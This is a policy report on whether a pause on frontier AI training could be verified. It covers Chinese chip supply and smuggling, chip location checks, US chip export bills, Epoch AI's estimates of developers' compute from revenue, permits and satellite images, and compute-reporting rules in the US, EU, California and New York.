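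The reported training run for V3 is consistent with DeepSeek having 5,000 chips or 50,000. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took a tenth of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. If V3's final run took the same share of DeepSeek's research compute that year, all of DeepSeek's research would have needed only about 3,200 chips running continuously. But DeepSeek may have needed many more to serve users, run experiments faster or train larger models that it never released. If a pause relied on developers' published papers, inspectors would have the same difficulty estimating how many chips a developer had.

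A House of Representatives committee concluded in a 2025 report that DeepSeek had used advanced Nvidia chips, and the Chip Security Act responds to the concerns in that report, according to Asianet Newsable.

### Other sources of compute

Epoch AI has the broadest count of Chinese hardware. It attributed 1.12 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to China, or about 5.5%, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). Epoch counts chips by owner, so its figure would normally exclude chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Another 3.36 million chips belong to smaller companies and unknown owners, and some of these could also be in China.

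Chinese developers may rent a substantial amount of computing power. Every leading Chinese model shows signs of having been trained on banned Blackwell chips, and the export lawyer Dan Fisher-Owens says this may have happened in data centres outside China, according to Technopolis News. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule could reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year, about five or six times Nvidia's annual rate of licensed sales to China. The forecast is only a rough guide to Chinese rentals, because a licence requirement could also deter customers who have no connection to China.

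Chinese companies can also buy domestic chips, mainly from Huawei. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading Ascend 910C chips in 2026. Each has about four-fifths of an H100's peak speed, so the planned output equals roughly 480,000 H100s. Google's partner Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The Huawei figure is an old target, and Epoch AI has tried to estimate actual output from public evidence. Huawei's manufacturers cannot buy ASML's most advanced machines, and the controls also restrict Huawei's supply of high-bandwidth memory. But Huawei's chips matter for a pause out of proportion to their number, because the United States cannot withhold them or require tracking devices in them.

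Smuggling is the hardest source to measure. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China during 2024, with a median of 140,000. The range is wide because researchers have to extrapolate from the cases that come to light. In one large case, the Justice Department charged three people in March 2026 with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of AI chips to China, according to NBC News. At $30,000 each, that would be about 83,000 chips, or fewer if the sum includes the servers that house them.

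Huang conceded at a Senate hearing on 3 December that smuggling continues, saying, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the controls. Senators also asked him about sales to Megaspeed, a company in Singapore (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Megaspeed reportedly made $12 billion of deals for Nvidia chips, some of which may have gone to China.

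### How a chip's location can be checked

Location verification is meant to catch smuggled chips after they have left the factory. In the version that relies on signal delay, a server at a known place sends the chip a message and measures how long the reply takes. The chip signs its reply with a secret key, so another machine cannot answer for it. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200,000 km per second. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 km there and back, so

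**maximum distance = 200,000 km/s × 0.010 s ÷ 2 = 1,000 km**

The real distance is usually shorter, since cables take detours and network equipment adds delay. A smuggler can slow the reply but cannot make it arrive sooner than the signal can travel. The method can therefore prove that a chip is within a certain distance, but not that it is far away. If the signal might travel by radio or by laser through space, at nearly 300,000 km per second, the safe limit for a 10-millisecond reply is 1,500 km.

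Whether 1,000 km is good enough depends on where the server is. A 10-millisecond reply to a server in Singapore rules out mainland China, whose nearest point is almost 2,000 km away. The same reply to a server in Hanoi rules out very little, because Guangzhou is only about 800 km away. Servers closer to the chip allow tighter limits. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimates that the best achievable accuracy is about 20 miles (32 km), according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), which corresponds to a round trip of about a third of a millisecond. That accuracy would identify the country in most cases, but a circle of that size can contain many data centres.

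A slow reply, or none, could mean that the chip is in China, or that it is in the right building with a poor connection or no power, so an inspector would have to follow up. Even an exact location doesn't show who is using the chip or what it is computing. A Chinese developer renting legally installed chips in Malaysia would pass every location check, as would an American developer breaking a pause in its own declared data centre.

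Nvidia already has a tool of this kind, called Fleet Intelligence. It covers more than 100,000 GPUs and uses signal delays and data reported by the servers to assess whether chips are where they should be, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). On 30 November, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds (newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the tool, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). Nvidia gave no start date. The tool currently covers about half a percent of the chips in Epoch AI's count.

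### The Chip Security Act and two related bills

The Chip Security Act would require some form of checking for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Its sponsors introduced it in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that the committee approved the bill by voice vote, while Legis1 gives a count of 42 to 0.

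The committee's version would let the Commerce Department choose among several mechanisms for verifying a chip's location, and periodic audits at the buyer's site would be enough. The department would have up to a year to impose the requirement, compared with 180 days in the original bill. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, argues that inspections should be random, as nuclear inspections are, because an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move chips before they arrive. Rehman also considers a year too long given how fast AI is advancing. The committee's version covers exported or transferred chips, so it would apparently not apply to chips already installed abroad unless they changed hands.

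The industry has mainly objected on grounds of feasibility. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia staff had told him privately they could meet the requirements. Nvidia never put this in writing and did not respond to requests for confirmation. Its decision three weeks later to require Fleet Intelligence lends some support to Foster's account, although the company has not explained whether the tool can prevent smuggling.

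The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that supports the bill, argues that tracking would allow more exports. Without tracking, it says, BIS has to choose between broad restrictions, which push buyers towards Chinese chips, and freer sales, which make smuggling easier. The argument is reasonable for countries such as Malaysia, where most buyers may be honest but some chips are smuggled out.

Congress has been considering the bill together with two others, which Faisal (2026) describes in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, restrict remote access, and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The MATCH Act would give allied countries 150 days to align their controls on chipmaking machines with American ones, and would require companies such as ASML to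 get US permission to service restricted machines in China. It is the only one of the three bills aimed at Huawei's supply.

Senator Tim Scott, the last legislator whose consent was needed, agreed on 3 December to add all three chip export bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The negotiated text released on 8 December included them, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), but both chambers still had to vote on it.

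### Would a pause hand the lead to China?

In September 2026, Trump rejected calls for a slowdown, saying that the United States was leading China and that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*. Amodei estimates that American companies are 6 to 12 months ahead. If he is right and Chinese companies kept their present speed, a one-year American pause would erase that lead.

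One reply is that Chinese companies could not keep up that speed because they have too few chips. Epoch AI's estimate of 1.12 million H100-equivalents for all of China is lower than its estimate of 1.7 million in use by OpenAI alone at the end of 2025. The gap would limit how many experiments Chinese developers could run and how many users they could serve, but it would do less to stop them from reaching the level at which American companies had paused. With its full allowance of 100,000 H200s, a single company could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in about five months. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given result by two-thirds each year, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute could also match the leader's existing model in about two years without any new chips. The compute gap is therefore a stronger argument for a pause of several months than for one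 of several years.

Another reply is that Chinese progress depends partly on copying. Developers can train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, a technique called distillation. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", The Next Web reported. If American companies stopped producing stronger models, their Chinese competitors would have nothing new to copy and might slow down as well. How much they would slow is disputed. One US official told Reuters that his government considers distillation the main reason for the narrowing gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Existing American models would stay on sale during a pause in training, so Chinese developers could keep learning from them.

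According to Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei answers in his November essay that the United States has other ways to restrain China and a large enough lead to take reasonable precautions. Amodei supports all three chip bills. Tighter controls could lengthen the American lead and so leave more time for a slowdown, but they could also make it harder to get China to agree to one.

The official Chinese response to the September calls suggests that this is a real problem. China described the calls as "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook", after Amodei wrote in an essay that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world. Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and malicious competition" would serve no one's interests. His statement attacked the motives behind the proposal but neither offered nor ruled out a mutual limit. Some prominent Chinese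 scientists had already gone further. In October 2025, the computer scientist Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of Baidu, signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. They signed as individuals, and there is little sign that the Chinese government shares their position.

A mutual deal would remove the objection, provided each side could check that the other was complying. The security specialist John Strand similarly told TechRadar that neither country can usefully hold back unless it trusts its rival to do the same. Existing chips would be harder to check than new ones. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that inspectors could follow new chips from the few factories that make them, but that hidden stocks become harder to find as a violation requires less compute. Satellites reliably detect data centres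 above about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones.

A site with ten thousand H100s running at 40% of their peak speed could perform about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, more than it took to train GPT-4. It would need about four years for a training run as large as Grok 4's. The United States and China could therefore use satellite images to check, with some confidence, a ban on runs larger than today's frontier runs, but checking a ban on GPT-4-sized runs would require inspectors, informants or records of chip sales.

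## Epoch AI: counting chips and data centres from public evidence

No public register lists the world's AI chips, so outsiders have to estimate their number from company accounts, news reports and satellite images. Epoch AI does this in linked datasets on chip sales, chip owners, chip users and large data centres. It publishes its methods and most of its calculations, so its results give a fair idea of what outsiders could learn during a pause without inspectors or legal powers.

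Epoch AI states most results in H100-equivalents, which its *AI Chip Users* (2026) defines by peak speed. Epoch divides the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the H100's figure, about 1,979 trillion, and multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 by this measure, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit uses only the speed on the specification sheet, so real performance can differ.

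### From revenue to chips

The count begins with the companies that sell chips. Nvidia reports its revenue from AI computing hardware every quarter but rarely says how many chips it sold. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip sales divides that revenue among chip types, using remarks in Nvidia's earnings reports, and then divides by an estimated price. In the financial year to January 2025, Nvidia took in $102.3 billion from this hardware. If about 80% came from the H100 and H200, known as the Hopper generation, at about $28,000 each, Nvidia sold

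**0.8 × $102.3 billion ÷ $28,000 ≈ 2.9 million chips**

This is close to the group's own figure of about 2.7 million for calendar year 2024. Price is a large source of error because published estimates for an H100 range from $20,000 to $40,000.

Nvidia's Jensen Huang later said that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million of the newer Blackwell chips outside China by October 2025. Epoch AI's model estimated 4.3 million and 2.54 million, which is slightly high for Hopper and about 15% low for Blackwell. The Hopper comparison is not a fully independent test, because Epoch AI adjusted its model in light of Nvidia's total. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, the group found a coding error in January 2026 that had made its count too low. Fixing the error pushed the Hopper total above Nvidia's, so the group also raised its price assumptions, and the two changes together left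 the total almost unchanged.

The estimates are less reliable for companies that disclose less. Google buys its TPUs through Broadcom, and Epoch AI estimates their number from Broadcom's comments on revenue and a model of what each chip costs to make. In January 2026, new assumptions about which TPU generations Google was buying raised the estimated computing power by 36%, but the estimated number of chips by only about 5%. In March, Epoch AI cut its estimate of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million to account for figures Amazon had disclosed. It had extrapolated the higher number from the chips at Project Rainier, the data centres Amazon built for Anthropic.

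### A worked example: Meta's Nvidia chips

Epoch AI then divides the chips among their owners. Nvidia does not publish sales by customer, but it has said several times that about half of its data-centre revenue comes from the hyperscalers, the largest cloud and internet companies. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip owners combines these statements with analysts' estimates and the buyers' capital spending.

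For Meta, the calculation starts with the analysts. Bloomberg put Meta's share of Nvidia's total revenue at 9.3% to 10%, while chip counts from the research firm Omdia imply about 8.4%. The group settled on 9.5%. Data-centre products brought in about 88% of Nvidia's revenue in 2024, and Meta presumably buys little else from Nvidia, so its share of data-centre revenue was

**9.5% ÷ 0.88 ≈ 11%**

These estimates stop in early 2025, and Nvidia's sales have grown very quickly since then. For later quarters, the group looked at Meta's capital spending, which reached $72 billion in 2025. If Meta's share had stayed at 11%, the part of its capital spending that went to Nvidia would have fallen in 2025, which seems unlikely because AI was presumably driving the increase in capital spending. The group therefore raised the share to about 13%. This figure is a judgement, because Meta does not report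 what it spends on chips. A second model, built directly from Meta's capital spending, gave 11% again.

Epoch AI then adjusts its estimates of the hyperscalers' shares so that they add up to the total Nvidia disclosed. For the quarter ending in January 2026, Nvidia said its top five customers made up slightly over half of data-centre revenue, so Epoch scaled all five shares down until they totalled 53%.

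Finally, large customers pay less per chip. If hyperscalers make up half the market and get a 10% discount, the number of chips they receive per dollar, relative to the market average, is

**(1 − 0.5 × 0.1) ÷ (1 − 0.1) ≈ 1.06**

With a 5% discount the factor is 1.03. A 13% share of revenue thus becomes 13.3% to 13.7% of the chips. Epoch AI runs the calculation thousands of times with different values for the uncertain inputs. It estimates that Meta had 1.84 million H100-equivalents of Nvidia chips at the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 1.42 to 2.37 million. That is about 14% of the 13 million or more that Nvidia had sold by then, which is consistent with the revenue share. In January 2024 Meta announced plans for a similar share, saying it would buy 340,000 Hopper chips that year, or 12.5% of estimated sales, but it never confirmed that it had.

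### From owning chips to using them

Meta's AI laboratory, Meta Superintelligence Labs, uses only part of this hardware. Adding AMD chips brings Meta's total to 2.31 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI assumes that about 74% of this, or 1.72 million, was installed and running at the end of 2025. Much of that capacity is used to choose advertisements and posts for Meta's social networks. Meta does not publish the split, so Epoch AI assigned 52% to the laboratory, with a range of 33% to 81%, in a step it calls "pretty rough". With a small amount of rented capacity, the laboratory had about 996,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 606,000 to 1.64 million.

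The top of that range is 2.7 times the bottom, compared with 1.7 times for Meta's Nvidia chips. Most of the added uncertainty is about how Meta divides its chips internally, which purchase records cannot show.

OpenAI requires a different method because it rents nearly all its computing power. Epoch AI converted the 1.9 GW that OpenAI disclosed into an estimate of 1.74 million H100-equivalents. It made a second estimate of 1.64 million from OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion for 2025. The estimates are further apart for the end of 2024, when the one based on cloud spending is about a third higher than the one based on power.

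Epoch AI published estimates for five American developers on 9 September 2026. The estimates are for the end of 2025, so all five have probably grown a great deal since then.

| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90% range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Power capacity that OpenAI disclosed |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google's chips and a rough guess at DeepMind's share |
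| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | OpenAI's estimate of Anthropic's power capacity |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta's chips and a rough guess at the laboratory's share |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Company statements and satellite images of Colossus |

OpenAI may not have ranked first, since its range lies entirely inside DeepMind's. The figure for Anthropic depends on a memo OpenAI wrote for its investors, and OpenAI had an interest in making a competitor look small. The chips at Amazon's Project Rainier campuses partly support that figure, because they alone came to between 500,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents. The documentation also gives a slightly higher figure for SpaceXAI, 635,000.

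At the end of 2025, half of OpenAI's compute, roughly 900,000 H100-equivalents, went to research and development, including training. In 2024 a larger share went to research. Anthropic spent most of its 2025 compute budget on research and training, and its prospectus shows the same for the first half of 2026. The September announcement gives no split for the other three developers.

Epoch AI uses reported spending to work out how OpenAI divides its computing power. About $8 billion of that spending went to research compute in 2025. An annual total would not show that a developer had moved chips from serving customers to a training run for two months. Epoch AI also counts a chip as used if a developer has access to it, even when the chip is idle.

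### How much of the world's compute the leading developers use

Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but many were still in transit, in storage or waiting for installation. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that about 16 million were operating if installation takes three months, and about 12 million if it takes six. OpenAI's 1.74 million would be 11% of the larger total or 15% of the smaller, so the published range is 10% to 15%. The author called these estimates more tentative than the group's usual data.

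The same article concluded that the five developers together probably had less than half of the world's operating compute. The September medians add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, which is 38% of a world total of 16 million, or 51% of the 12 million that would be operating if installation took longer. Slower installation would also lower the figures for DeepMind and Meta, so the combined share would probably still be below half, but only slightly. Cloud companies also run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on their own services, and counting all of that compute could raise the share by as much as five percentage points.

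Ownership is much more concentrated. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. A rule for these five owners would therefore cover far more hardware than a rule for the five developers, but much of that hardware serves advertising, video, scientific research and smaller AI companies.

The developers' share of the world's computing power may be rising. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's compute spending was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, while the computing power of all chips sold each quarter was growing about 2.5-fold. If two developers had a fifth of the world's computing power and their share grew by a third each year, they would have two-fifths after two and a half years. A pause that covered only the leading developers would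 then restrict a larger share of the world's hardware than it would have in 2025.

Nobody has a full breakdown of who owns roughly a quarter of Nvidia's compute, which is more than 3 million H100-equivalents, or about as much as OpenAI and DeepMind used combined. Much of it probably belongs to dozens of small cloud companies. Epoch AI separately estimates that smugglers brought between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into mainland China in 2024 and 2025. Its median estimate for all the Nvidia compute that China has bought legally since 2022 is 400,000.

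### Satellite images, permits and power

Epoch AI has a separate dataset of individual data centres. Its *Methodology* describes how the researchers find sites through news reports, permits and satellite images. From above, an AI data centre looks like a warehouse, but it usually has rows of cooling units, backup generators and an electrical substation nearby. The generators burn diesel, so American operators normally need an air-quality permit, which often gives the number and size of the generators.

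The cooling equipment shows roughly how much power the computers can draw, because nearly all of that power turns into heat. At a Google building in Omaha, the researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and used their model to estimate a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit for the building listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts. To estimate the number of chips, they divide the cooling capacity by an allowance for heat from other equipment, which gives the power available for computing, and then divide that by the power each chip needs.

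Few sites allow such a close match. The researchers cautioned in TechSpot that cooling capacity can vary by a factor of two depending on fan speed. When they compared the model with other evidence, its results were between 77% and 118% of the reference value, and they expect power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. Combining several sources gives better estimates. According to Epoch AI, SpaceX's filing implied about 830 megawatts of server power at Colossus II in June 2026, while the cooling equipment could support about 850 megawatts and the gas turbines about 900.

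For the last step, from power to chips, Epoch AI often infers which chips a site holds from what the owner was buying at the time. Its *AI data centers updates* records that on 6 November 2026 the group cut its estimate for a Huawei data centre in Wuhu from 97,000 to 53,000 H100-equivalents, because it had changed its view of which chips were inside. Its estimate of the site's power barely moved, from 199 to 197 megawatts.

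The dataset is also incomplete. By Epoch AI's count, it had grown to 99 sites with 15.7 GW of power capacity for computing. On 3 December 2026, the group estimated that it covered 46% of the world's operating AI compute, with a range of 30% to 79%. It is most likely to miss sites below 100 MW. Amazon's standard buildings, for example, can hold tens of thousands of chips without obvious cooling fans outside.

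### Corrections and criticism

Epoch AI's data-centre estimates change often, sometimes by a lot. Its researchers once calculated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin, an unrealistic figure for its size, because they had mistaken one type of cooling unit for another. They had also credited OpenAI's site in Abilene with about 600 megawatts in April 2026. After a post by Oracle implied that the true figure was about 300 megawatts, they moved the 600-megawatt estimate to late May, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog*. They cut the planned size of Meta's Prometheus site from 1.2 million to 1.0 million H100-equivalents after an industry expert told them that some of the buildings had other uses.

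On 27 November 2026, Epoch AI made another large correction, this time upward, raising its estimate for Colossus II from 1.11 million to 1.48 million H100-equivalents. The increase is larger than the whole of Colossus I. Epoch AI listed the change as a revision, not as construction progress, so the entry does not show when the extra chips began running.

Other analysts sometimes reach different results. Data Center Richness noted in *Data Centers 2026* that Epoch AI expected Amazon's Indiana campus for Anthropic to be the first site to reach 1 GW, while SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth. The Federation of American Scientists points out in *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* that Epoch AI's published method does not explain in detail how to analyse the images, which makes the work harder to repeat. SemiAnalysis sells its own model and does not publish it.

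Analysts can still use the images to correct a company's claims. In January 2026, Tom's Hardware reported that satellite evidence suggested Colossus II had only about 350 megawatts of cooling, well short of the 1 gigawatt Musk had announced. But a company breaking a pause would try to hide its capacity, not overstate it as Musk did.

### What outsiders could see during a pause

A large new data centre would be hard to hide. xAI bought the warehouse for Colossus II on 7 March 2025, and by 22 August SemiAnalysis had counted 119 cooling units there, enough to cool roughly 110,000 GPUs. Epoch AI later estimated that a first cluster of that size was running by October. Outsiders could therefore have warned about the site before it opened, provided they knew where to look and the operator used visible cooling.

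They could also notice a jump in capacity at an existing site. On 30 November 2026 the estimate for Meta's Prometheus rose from 536,000 to 770,000 H100-equivalents as more of it came online. Chip production would show up in quarterly revenue, but companies report that weeks after the quarter ends, and observers can't tell from it where the chips went. Stockpiling would be harder to spot. If 12 to 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were running, 4 to 8 million were not, and a developer could hide a reserve among chips awaiting installation.

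A training run on chips that are already working would leave almost no trace in this evidence. A run the size of Grok 4's needs about 160,000 H100s for 90 days at 40% of their peak speed:

**5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ seconds) ≈ 160,000**

That is about 9% of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. OpenAI could take the capacity from experiments or customers, without needing a new building, permit or chip. Even a perfect count of its chips would not reveal the run, and the actual count is far from perfect. The range for OpenAI's total is almost six times the size of the run, and the November revision to Colossus II was more than twice the size of the run.

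When developers share a site, it is even harder to know whom to question. SpaceX owns the chips at Colossus II, but in August 2026 Anthropic, Cursor and SpaceX's laboratory were all using them, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. An observer who learned that a forbidden run was taking place there would still not know which of the three was responsible. Drones with thermal cameras can help show when a site has started operating, but they can't show who is using it.

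Some of the best evidence also depends on companies choosing to publish it. OpenAI volunteered its power figures, and a developer that intended to break a pause could stop publishing such figures. Outsiders would still have a rough view of total capacity, because Nvidia has to report its revenue to investors and satellites can photograph data centres without the operator's permission. Estimates for individual developers would lose the most accuracy. To find a forbidden training run on existing chips, inspectors would need the developer's own records, a cloud company's cooperation or the on-chip monitoring that some treaty proposals include.

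## Laws that make developers report computing power

Governments can make companies hand over some of the records that outsiders lack. The United States did so briefly under an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023, seven months after the Future of Life Institute asked regulators, in its letter, to track large pools of computing power. The order required companies to report large training runs and large clusters. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The main laws on frontier AI in the European Union, California and New York concern models and the companies that make them, so a developer can buy chips without notifying the officials who enforce those laws.

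### What the 2023 order required

Section 4.2 of the order, published in the Federal Register (2023), required the Commerce Department to collect reports on both models and hardware. The model reports covered "dual-use foundation models", meaning powerful general-purpose models that could pose a serious security risk. Companies developing such models, or showing an intent to develop them, had to describe their current and planned training, say who held the models' weights and how the weights were protected, and share the results of safety tests. Until the department set its own criteria, the requirement applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

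The hardware reports would come from anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster, and had to give its location and total computing power. The owner did not need to train models, so the duty also reached cloud companies such as Microsoft and Oracle. A cluster counted as large if its machines were in a single data centre, had network links faster than 100 gigabits per second, and had a theoretical peak of 10²⁰ operations per second for training AI. With chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, about the speed of an Nvidia H100, that is

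**10²⁰ ÷ 10¹⁵ = 100,000 chips**

The order did not specify a number format, so an owner who counted the faster 8-bit operations would reach the threshold with about 50,000 chips. Twitter's reported 10,000 GPUs were far below the threshold by either count, so Musk would not have had to report the cluster if the order had been in force in early 2023.

At 40% of its peak speed, a cluster exactly at the threshold would complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about a month:

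**10²⁶ ÷ (10²⁰ × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 29 days**

The two thresholds are therefore fairly consistent. A developer with half as many chips would need about two months for the same run, and would have to report the model but not the cluster. But neither threshold would have helped to verify compliance with the Future of Life Institute's proposed pause, because training GPT-4 took only about a fifth of the computing power in the order's threshold for models. A developer could have used two or three times as much computing power as GPT-4 took, on a cluster below the reporting threshold, without having to report the model either.

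### The 2024 draft rule

The Commerce Department gave the job to BIS, its export-control bureau. In January 2024, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. In September, it proposed a rule (Federal Register, 2024) that would require companies to notify it every quarter of any training run above 10²⁶ operations, or any large cluster, that they planned within the next six months. BIS would then send detailed questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer.

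In each of the seven quarters after filing a notice, a company with no further plans would also have had to confirm that it had none. During a pause, BIS would therefore have had a written statement from each of these companies that it was not preparing a large run.

The draft changed the definition of a cluster by raising the minimum network speed to 300 gigabits per second and dropping the condition that all the machines be in one data centre. The second change meant that an owner could not avoid reporting by spreading a fast-connected cluster over several buildings. The draft also specified that peak computing speed should exclude sparsity, a shortcut that skips some zeros in the arithmetic and lets manufacturers advertise about twice the speed.

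BIS would usually have learned of a cluster before anyone used it. Suppose a company decided to build one on 16 April, the day after a filing date. Its next notice would be due on 15 July. If the company built as fast as SpaceX did at Colossus (122 days), the cluster would start up on 16 August, about a month after BIS received the notice. At the pace of Colossus II (91 days), it would start up on 16 July, only a day after the notice.

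The six-month window is also short compared with how far ahead developers now sign contracts. OpenAI announced its Ohio lease in August 2026 for capacity that starts to arrive in 2028, so the draft rule might not have required OpenAI to report the site until the middle of 2027. OpenAI might not have had to report it at all, because it will only lease the capacity and the draft does not define possession. The builder would probably have had to report the site instead.

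BIS expected the rule to affect no more than 15 companies, which would together spend about 5,000 hours a year complying. It justified the rule mainly by the needs of the defence industry. It wanted to know which models military suppliers could rely on, and whether the government should act to "stimulate development". BIS would also have asked companies for test results on dangerous abilities, including whether a model could copy itself. A register made for these purposes would still have listed most of the clusters that a pause would need to cover.

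BIS took comments until October 2024 but never issued a final rule. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* reports that Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. Grok-3, probably the first model above the order's threshold, came out the following month.

Ansari argues that the order still set a useful precedent because it showed that governments can administer reporting based on compute. That seems right for a survey of a few cooperative companies, though nobody tested whether their answers were complete. The order also lasted less than fifteen months. If a pause depended on reports required by an executive order, a new president could end the reporting by revoking the order.

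### Europe, California and New York

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer then has to assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is above this threshold, while DeepSeek-V3 used about a third of that amount. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. The Commission tells developers in its guidelines to estimate the total before they start the main training run, so the notice can arrive before the model exists. A 100,000-chip cluster running at 40% of its peak speed passes 10²⁵ operations in about three days, so a company that started a run as soon as it had planned it could be far past the threshold before its notice was due.

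California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It places heavier duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, who must publish a safety framework, release a report with each new frontier model, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models they use internally. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses similar thresholds but gives developers less time to report a safety incident.

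| Rule | What it covers | Threshold | When notice is due | Does a regulator learn of a chip purchase before use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US draft rule of 2024 (never final) | Models and hardware | 10²⁶ FLOP, or a cluster with 10²⁰ FLOP per second | Every quarter, for plans up to six months ahead | Usually, if the cluster is large enough |
| EU AI Act | Models | 10²⁵ FLOP | Within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that the model will | No |
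| California SB 53 | Models and companies | 10²⁶ FLOP, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | At release for the model report, usually within 15 days for incidents | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Models and companies | 10²⁶ FLOP and $500 million in revenue | Within 72 hours for incidents | No |

The EU's law would be the most useful of the three during a pause, because it can give a regulator advance notice of a training run. If developers reported only at release, a regulator would learn of a violation after the model had been trained, and would get no report at all if the developer kept the model for internal use. The EU can also ask for a developer's technical documentation, which must include the computing resources and time used for training. That would help an investigator reconstruct a past run, but it does not give the Commission a list of the developer's chips.

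A California bill introduced on 7 December 2026 would require much more. Large frontier developers would have to publish monthly, independently verified reports on how they split their compute between research and development, serving customers, and reducing risks, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. If the reports gave amounts as well as percentages, they would also show how fast each developer's supply was growing, but they would include new chips only once the developer could use them.

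### Federal policy in 2026

The Trump administration has shifted its focus from computing power to what models can do. A June 2026 order called for a classified benchmark of hacking abilities to identify "covered frontier models", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The Congressional Research Service describes the oversight as voluntary and short of formal licensing. The administration reportedly completed a framework for these models in August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress, a think tank.

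A capability test measures dangerous abilities directly and can identify a small model that is skilled at hacking. But a developer has to train the model, at least partly, before anyone can test it, so a capability threshold is better suited to blocking a release than to stopping a training run before it starts.

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of control the companies agreed to. Each company should monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and set up an independent board committee to oversee all this. None of the four layers includes reporting or limiting compute. Nvidia knows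 a great deal about who buys AI chips, but the auditors would not check its sales.

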